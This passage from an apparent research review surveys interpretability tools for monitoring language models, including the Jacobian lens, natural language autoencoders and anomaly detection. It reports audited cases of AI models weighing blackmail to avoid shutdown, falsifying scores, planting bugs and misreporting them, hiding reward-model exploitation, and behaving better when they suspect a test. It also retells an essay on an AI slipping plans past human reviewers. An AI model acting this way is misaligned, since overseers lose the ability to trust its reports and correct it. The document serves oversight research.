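Schut and colleagues used chess puzzles to teach a concept without describing it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) present a method that could provide something similar for language models. They point out that it may be possible to give examples of a direction even when it is hard to describe. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to take any direction in the original model's activations and write text that strongly activates it. The training reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the new text. The training needs no labels, and anyone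 can check an example by running the original model on it.

Eight of these texts were enough to activate 89% of the SAE latents tested. In another test, a language model read eight texts for a direction and chose the direction's concept from ten descriptions. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when it read the best matches from a large collection of ordinary text.

Scoring such a test requires knowing the right answer, so the test can't show that the method would reveal a concept nobody can name. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained hidden triggers into the model and used their method to identify each trigger from the direction that detected it. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts named it. None did when the trigger was a three-digit code, even though such a code is easy to name and the modified model responded to it reliably.

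That failure matters for the third condition because a direction that the tool fails to describe may still have a description as short as "864". Researchers would need to show that the same tools succeed on ordinary concepts of a similar kind before treating weak descriptions as a sign of a foreign concept.

### How far the demonstrated concepts are from human ones

There is good evidence, even in language models, for the least unfamiliar kind of unnamed concept, one that is easy to state. An example is the curve that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found for imprecision in scientific writing.

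The AlphaZero study is fairly good evidence for concepts that people can learn only through examples and practice, though it is small and comes from a chess program that never learned from people. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to share human concepts. The study also suggests that learning such a concept may not be enough to monitor it. Some of the best players in the world studied examples that researchers had selected for them and still missed about half of the new puzzles. Safety reviewers with that level of understanding could not reliably judge the cases a monitor flagged.

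None of these experiments demonstrates a concept whose description is too long for people to use. Schut and colleagues had trouble summarising their chess concepts, which could mean that the concepts need such long descriptions, that the vectors mix several ideas, or that nobody has studied them for long enough. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to write the long description and show that it predicts when the vector is active in cases where every short one fails.

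The experiments also provide no evidence that any concept is impossible for people to learn. A failed lesson shows only that one teaching method didn't work, and the grandmasters' lessons were short.

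## Whether consequential reasoning passes through representations that words can name

A model could have many concepts that nobody can name and still be easy to monitor, as long as the reasoning behind its important decisions uses concepts that people can name. The best evidence that this at least sometimes happens comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that several Claude models hold a small, changing set of representations tied to words and depend on them for much of their silent multi-step reasoning.

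Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain's specialised processes share information through a small common channel, and people can report only what reaches it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the findings that matter for monitoring don't depend on the answer.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

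Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how an activation in a middle layer affects what the model goes on to write. If researchers change one activation slightly, the last layer's activations change too, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes this relationship is nearly linear, so a *d* × *d* matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them over passages and positions:

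*J* = average of ∂(last-layer activation at *t*′) ÷ ∂(activation at *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation *x*, they multiply it by *J* and treat the result as if it came from the model's last layer:

lens(*x*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jx*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of tokens.

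The averaging matters because an activation's effect in any one prompt depends on both what the activation represents and what output that prompt calls for. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all 1,000 prompts, and raises the score of "8" by 2 in the ten prompts that ask about legs. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.02 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

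In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout partway through the network. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed to "6".

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and reads the activation directly. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. The J-lens's own readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just show the next word.

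### The J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, and combinations of these vectors can typically produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. They usually set *k* to 25 or less.

The part of an activation "outside the J-space" is whatever remains after rebuilding the activation as closely as possible from a short list of words, not a separate compartment of the model. The J-space is not a linear subspace, so the sum of two of its points can fall outside it. Suppose activations have two numbers, *k* is 1, and the only J-lens vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The J-space is then two half-lines starting at the origin. It contains (2, 0) and (0, 3) but not their sum, (2, 3). The nearest J-space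 point to (2, 3) is (0, 3), which leaves a remainder of (2, 0), even though that remainder also lies along a word's direction.

To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically found about 25, which together explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The number of separate ideas may be smaller, because several vectors can represent one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readouts at any one point.

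### A small share of the variance with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues then tested how much this small share matters. Without using the lens, they built a representation of each concept by recording the model's activation when someone asked about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each representation into its J-space part, which typically had 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while using one part or the other to swap its choice for another.

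A second experiment used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. The researchers built a representation of the unspoken middle step and swapped it. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the representation's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's five likeliest answers | Answer to the two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
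| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space strengths held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the rest of the representation worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

The item-naming results are less surprising than they look, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output words, so these directions were likely to affect which word it output. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size, so this test doesn't compare the two kinds of direction at their normal strengths. The two-step results are better evidence, because the model never outputs the middle step. Swapping the middle step also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" direction probably didn't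 work by containing a trace of "8".

### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the J-space's contents matter at their natural strength by removing them. At each token, they deleted the activation's component along the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for the words the model was most likely to write next. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

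Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. On factual recall, it kept its score when it could choose among options but did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. That claim is too broad given the TriviaQA result.

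Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, monitoring the text and monitoring the J-space would each reveal some reasoning that the other misses.

A further experiment tested whether a model uses a word that is present in its J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally common in the readouts for all of these tasks, so the presence of a word doesn't show that the current task depends on it.

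The second experiment is more worrying for monitoring. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Line length is a simple concept with an obvious name, and the model used it to control what it wrote without any sign of it in the J-space.

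### Alignment audits

In the audits, Gurnee and colleagues looked for reasoning that the models hadn't written down. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" appeared in the readout, followed by "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

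The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of that second kind, such as "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model had probably behaved well partly because it suspected a test, though it still refused in most runs. The researchers compared these results only with the unaltered model. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words instead, as a control, would have shown whether general disruption contributed.

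Other cases came from Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file containing the score, and "manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values. In another case, it failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one. "Panic" and "fake" appeared before its own text contained any word related to deception.

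The researchers also examined models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its readouts as it began to respond, but they almost never appeared in a normal model's. Another had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a normal model's readouts, and the logit lens didn't show them either.

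These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. They counted words from a fixed list about deception in the first model, and words describing the known hidden objective in the second. The J-lens removes the labelling step that SAEs need, because each direction comes with a word. Someone still has to decide in advance which words are alarming, although a person reading the lens's full output might notice one that nobody expected.

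The cheating model's training may also have made it easier to detect. Its developers first trained it on documents describing how to cheat, and the deception words were already common in its readouts after this training, before it had practised cheating. A model that learned to cheat only by trial and error might associate cheating with those words less strongly.

### From reading words to monitoring a model

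Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as one auditing tool among several, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. If training reinforces misbehaviour often enough, it could become automatic, like breaking lines at the right width, and bypass the J-space. They cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and they don't know what mechanism determines which representations enter it.

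The basic lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, and many words are longer than one token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". The researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words from the activations that precede each word, and it recovered long words about as well as short ones. They also trained a model to generate whole phrases, such as "personal leverage over him" for the blackmail emails. These extensions help with concepts that take several words to express, but they can't show a concept that no available phrase expresses.

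Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these readouts are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something meaningful that they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how common such readouts are. Pierucci and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about SAE latents that nobody can label.

Even a readout made of familiar words has no grammar to show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight". A monitor could see the same words from a model that plans to deceive a user and from one that suspects the user of deceiving it.

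Because the researchers searched for directions linked to words, they could only have found a workspace made of such directions. They suggest that language models may favour words because words are all they produce, but also that the true workspace may contain more than the J-space. One of their measurements supports the second possibility. In some layers, the SAE latents most closely aligned with the J-space had a stronger effect on the next layer than the J-lens vectors. The researchers conclude that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

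To find out what lies outside the J-space, they used an SAE with about a million latents and measured how strongly each latent's direction pointed to a few particular words. In any layer, at most about 15% of the latents pointed strongly to a few words, not counting those that mainly trigger the next word. The others seemed to do mostly bookkeeping, such as tracking the loop variable in code that counts down or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

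The count doesn't show that everything outside the J-space is like this, because it includes only what the SAE learned, and SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained. It also relies on people or models to judge what the latents are for. A concept with no human counterpart would also point to no particular word, and its label might describe some incidental property of the texts that activated it most.

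One latent in the paper activated most on technical passages, on subjects such as neutron capture and the expansion of the universe, so a labeller might have called it "technical exposition". The J-lens instead linked it to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the latent reduced the number of runs in which the model called the blackmail scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10. If no words had fitted the latent, the lens probably could not have corrected the likely label.

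The J-space results also show that a small share of the variance can determine a model's answer. The same could be true of the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, which is often more than 10% of the total, so it is hard to dismiss that share for being small. However, these experiments give no evidence that decisive reasoning takes place there.

### Training that changes the readout

If models reason with representations of what they might say, training them to say different things should change how they reason. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted 10,000 task transcripts with a question asking the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. They then trained it only on written answers that applied ethical principles to the situation, and tested it without asking it to reflect.

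One test required a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. The average dishonesty score, where 0 means openly admitting that the bug was planted and 1 means presenting it as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, in which the model was instructed to mislead users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing those directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement on the second test came from something other than the listed words.

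This experiment strongly supports the link between words and behaviour. It also shows that training can change what a J-space monitor detects. Here, the readout and the behaviour improved together. If developers rewarded a model for keeping alarming words out of its readout, it might learn to do the same things without those words appearing. Yudkowsky gave the same warning about training against any detector of bad thoughts.

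### Outside reviews and replications

Neel Nanda was one of several outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he was convinced that models have some kind of "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results. He expects the J-lens to be useful in practice, for example for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour during an audit, but limited. Anthropic notes that his commentary also included an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

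*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the research, and they report that Anthropic's paper changed during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions.

Others have rebuilt the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example and interprets the Spanish experiment as evidence of two routes for using the same fact, only one of which supports explicit reports and flexible reasoning. *JLence* reimplements the method for four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and runs on a single Mac.

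One reader argued that the researchers had found a better way to pick out meaningful directions rather than a separate channel, because the J-lens vectors together span the whole activation space. That is a fair objection to the word "space". Nanda replied that the important finding was about representations of intermediate results, which belong to neither the input nor the output. That finding matters more for monitoring than whether the J-space has a clear boundary.

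Viswanath split concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, injected one part at a time, and asked the model what it noticed. The model never named the concept when only the outside part was injected, even though the injection made the concept's word far more likely. A natural language autoencoder's prose descriptions included the concept almost every time, with no false alarms in four kinds of control. This suggests that a model can be affected by information that it can't report but that another tool can put into words. However, the injections were artificial and may not resemble anything that happens in normal use.

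That kind of autoencoder also supplied the answers treated as correct in one of Anthropic's tests, in which an AI agent investigated 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. Viswanath quotes Nanda, who doubts that the autoencoders are reliable enough for this use. If they aren't, the test shows how often the two tools agree, but not which is right when they disagree.

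Another reader tested the lens as a detector on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The reader used the lens to detect whether the model had followed the hint, testing only cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned one. On new kinds of hints, the lens did no better than a method that counted words in the transcript. The test covered only one model and one behaviour, but unlike the audits, it measured how well the lens separates cases whose correct labels are known.

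### "Deep Deceptiveness"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in his essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a monitor could fail even if it read all of a model's thoughts and named each one correctly. He makes the argument through a story that he admits is fanciful.

In the story, developers have trained an AI against deception until it shuts down any thought that leads towards deception. The AI designs experiments for a laboratory whose human staff review long sets of instructions before starting work, and sometimes reject them. The AI can't think about this review, because doing so is a first step towards deceiving the reviewers. But it can notice that longer instructions cause longer delays, and it wrongly infers a small risk that a very long set would lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

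The AI treats the delays like any other obstacle. It finds that they depend on how long and how unusual the instructions are, and on what the operators have been asking that day. Its thoughts stop whenever they get close to the operators' reasons. A general troubleshooting process detects these interruptions and tries a technique that has worked on other problems. It redraws the situation as a network of points and weighted links, then searches for a path to the goal. The resulting plan is to send about a dozen short requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, although the AI never had a thought that its detector recognised as deceptive.

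Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If misleading its operators would help an AI achieve its goals, and the AI is good at solving problems in general, it can discover and use that fact in many ways. Each technique in the story is also useful for honest work, and a detector that reacted to abstract networks would interfere with planning routes or playing strategy games.

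A monitor built on human concepts could satisfy all four assumptions and still miss this plan. The AI's activity might split cleanly into features, the tool might capture all of them, people might name each one correctly, and "deception" might be at the top of the watch list. The monitor would detect "delay", "schedule" and "weekday", but the feature for deception would stay inactive because nothing in the AI represents the plan as deceptive.

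Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, thought that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. This seems a good reply to the story as told, because a faithful report would say that the AI had chosen the weekday to avoid delays, and anyone who knew what caused the delays would see the problem. Soares answered that training an AI to report faithfully has a similar difficulty, since an AI can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it. He also said that researchers at major laboratories had seemed to him to be proposing just to penalise deception.

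Xu also asked why the AI would take such an elaborate detour instead of doing something more ordinary, and Soares accepted that this needed more explanation. The AI takes the detour only because training has blocked the direct route. A monitor that developers never use in training doesn't push a model toward detours, so the model could reason openly about avoiding review, and the monitor might detect it. The story is a stronger argument against training on a detector's output than against using the detector only for monitoring. But the deeper problem can arise without a detour, because a model might never have learned that the delays were reviews.

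The J-lens audits give some evidence against the story as a description of current models. When Opus 4.6 falsified its score, "manipulation" was active in its J-space, so the model seems to have represented the action as a whole and not only its separate steps. But the paper presents such cases as examples, so they can't show how often models deceive people without any such word appearing. Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning about the supposedly simulated internet is somewhat closer to Soares's picture, since Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

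Soares's own suggestions don't rely on recognising deception as such. One is to build an AI whose goals deception would not serve. Another is to raise an alarm whenever a new combination of ideas sharply increases the AI's expected chance of success, and to have many competent people review the combination. The second would require a tool that can read the AI's expectations, and people who understand its thinking very well. The operators in his story could also have learned from the laboratory's records that the longest instructions so far had received unusually little review.

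## Methods that search without labels chosen in advance

The AI in Soares's story gets past a deception monitor because none of its thoughts is about deceiving anyone. Some newer methods start without a list of things to look for. One approach describes whatever an activation contains in ordinary language, which gives an overseer something to investigate, though the description may be wrong. Another flags unusual activity without describing it, so the overseer has to work out what caused it.

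### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that Anthropic now uses to audit models before release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both built from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error:

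loss = average of ‖*x* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *x* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate of *x* from *z*. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces the ones that yield the closest estimates. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Unlike an SAE, which has a fixed dictionary, an NLA can describe an activation with any sentence.

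The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on those guesses. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. After the warm start, the NLAs recovered 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training on the rebuilding error raised this to 60–80%, an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4.

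Searching without labels chosen in advance can reveal concepts that researchers would be unlikely to look for, such as the user's real native language. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

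NLAs take too much compute for routine monitoring. They generate about 500 tokens of description per activation, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. For now, they are tools for investigating transcripts already selected by other means.

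### False claims in the descriptions

NLAs often confabulate, or invent details. One NLA, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted the checkable claims from many NLA descriptions. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details, according to figures that *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

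Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description indicated a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

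A false description can still allow an accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

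Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something similar on a small open model, using the NLA's own reconstructor to check which of two descriptions led to a closer match with the real activation. A description of the right activation gave a closer match than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than a copy of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could be close to the 50% expected by chance.

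In one example, the false copy changed "trademark" to "copyright". Such changes increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The test covered only claims that someone could check against the conversation. Results might be better or worse for claims about the model's plans or motives, but nobody has verified answers to check those against.

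Zhang and Turner showed that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from text that is almost entirely false. They asked Claude to write false guesses for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual on another small open model. A language model judged 99.3% of this NLA's claims implausible, but the NLA still recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one with an ordinary warm start. The ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims also fell from 21% to 7.6% during training on the reconstruction error. One likely reason both reconstructed activations well is that they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the paragraph about that word contributes most to the reconstruction.

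These small NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the figures may not carry over to large models. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that longer training improved some NLAs' reconstruction but made them less useful for inferring when a passage was written and for identifying how a model had solved a mathematics problem.

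They also added a short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In both cases, the judge could check only claims about the text or its likely continuation, so the method doesn't directly train a verbalizer to describe the model's reasoning accurately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* also judges claims one at a time, and compares the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to an independent one.

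### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without writing that it does. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of testing if a language model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions.

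By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai. The comparison with ordinary conversations matters because checking 50 NLA descriptions per transcript creates many chances for a false reference to a test. If one description in 1,000 contained such an error, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts.

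Nobody can observe the model's real suspicion, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Strengthening a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and weakening it lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

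These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something that separates tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this something need not be a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. The J-space experiment on the blackmail scenario slightly weakens this objection, because removing words such as "fictional" changed what the model did as well as what it wrote.

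The measure also missed known cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA measure showed, apparently because the 50 randomly sampled tokens were seldom near the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test.

The researchers had chosen a human concept, awareness of being tested, before they searched the descriptions. An NLA can be trained without a list of concepts, but someone still has to decide what to count across thousands of descriptions.

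### The hidden-objective audit

A test with a known answer shows more clearly what an NLA can add. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One habit it learned was putting chocolate in recipes.

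Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the root cause of a model's odd habits, which was that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs without access to the model's training data, while agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases" in the descriptions. SAEs revealed individual quirks, for example through a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the concept connecting them. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. So an SAE can help investigators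 discover a concept, but mainly when its training text contains enough examples for it to learn a latent.

The NLA had a subtler advantage. Its two networks began as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights held knowledge of the invented paper even though their later training data didn't include it. The verbalizer might have read the motive from the activation, or it might have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the motive from its own memory. An auditor can use the clue either way, because the knowledge came from the suspect model. The difference matters for a monitor, because a model that knows about a bias wasn't necessarily thinking about it when it acted.

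A success rate of 12–15% may be enough for some audits. If runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one success 72–80% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The results also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, while one trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the model's quirks and sometimes named the Oxford paper.

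Reading activations was not always the best method. When agents could search the invented documents directly, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Denamganaï also cites a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, in which tools that only questioned the models did better than tools that read their activations.

### Garbled descriptions and concepts without words

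The hidden objective was easy to put into words because the model had learned it from English documents. The audit therefore doesn't test whether an NLA would reveal a concept that people lack. An NLA always produces text, and the warm start and drift penalty keep that text close to ordinary English. If an activation contained a distinction with no human counterpart, the verbalizer would probably describe the nearest familiar theme. Whatever the description left out would add to the rebuilding error, but the error wouldn't distinguish it from any other missing information.

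In some early runs without the warm start, reconstruction improved while the text became garbled. The two networks were apparently developing a private code, as the agents trained to cooperate in earlier experiments had done. This shows that text can preserve information about an activation without being readable to people, and that reconstruction error can't be used to distinguish readable text from a private code.

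The garbled text did not necessarily express non-human concepts, because a private code can also express familiar ones. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to work out what particular strings meant, then check whether any of them expressed a distinction that ordinary descriptions could not capture.

An activation may contain an unfamiliar distinction even when an NLA rebuilds it well from a readable description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the points and translated the text into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording and suggests that much of the recovered variance depends on meanings people can read. But the false descriptions in Zhang and Turner's experiment also recovered most of the variance, so a good reconstruction can come from a few correct words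 and a rough theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it. But such a trigger can still be easy for a person to name, like the three-digit codes that De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted.

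### Comparing a model before and after training

When developers trust an earlier version of a model, they can look for what training changed instead of what the model contains. They run both versions on the same text and subtract the earlier version's activation from the later one's. In the three-number example, if training changed an activation from (3, 4, 2) to (3, 4, −2), the difference would be (0, 0, −4). This isolates the third number, which controlled the safety check, although nobody had named it or suspected that it mattered. Developers would still have to find out what that number does.

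Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the differences between a test model's activations and those of its original version. Each test model had learned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of them. Training the NLA on activation differences improved the results, including on models not used in its training.

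A secret word is an unusually easy target because it is a single change that by definition has a name. Post-training a commercial model changes thousands of things at once, most of them intended, and a dangerous change would be only one among the thousands. The comparison also cannot reveal a problem that both versions share, such as a tendency learned in pre-training.

### Detecting unusual activity

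Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need a description at all. It starts with a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and flags cases where the model seems to be working differently. A common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an activation *x* is from the trusted average *μ*, allowing for how much trusted activations usually vary:

distance² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

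Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation in each direction. Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation. An activation 10 units from the average along the first axis has a squared distance of 1. An activation 5 units from the average along the second axis has a squared distance of 25, so it is much more unusual.

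Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the Alice set, then tested how well the detectors separated the two behaviours on harder questions with new names. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

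| Questions | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked very well for arithmetic, but on some other questions the average detector did no better than guessing. Picking the best detector requires knowing which cases are anomalous, so a company facing an unknown danger should expect results closer to the average. The detectors can also react to the wrong difference. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, and a detector could do well by noticing only that the name was different. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

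One of the scores counted the SAE latents that were active on a test example but never on the trusted examples. On Llama it averaged 0.737, against 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The SAE had been trained on the original model, so it might have lacked latents for behaviour that arose in the later training.

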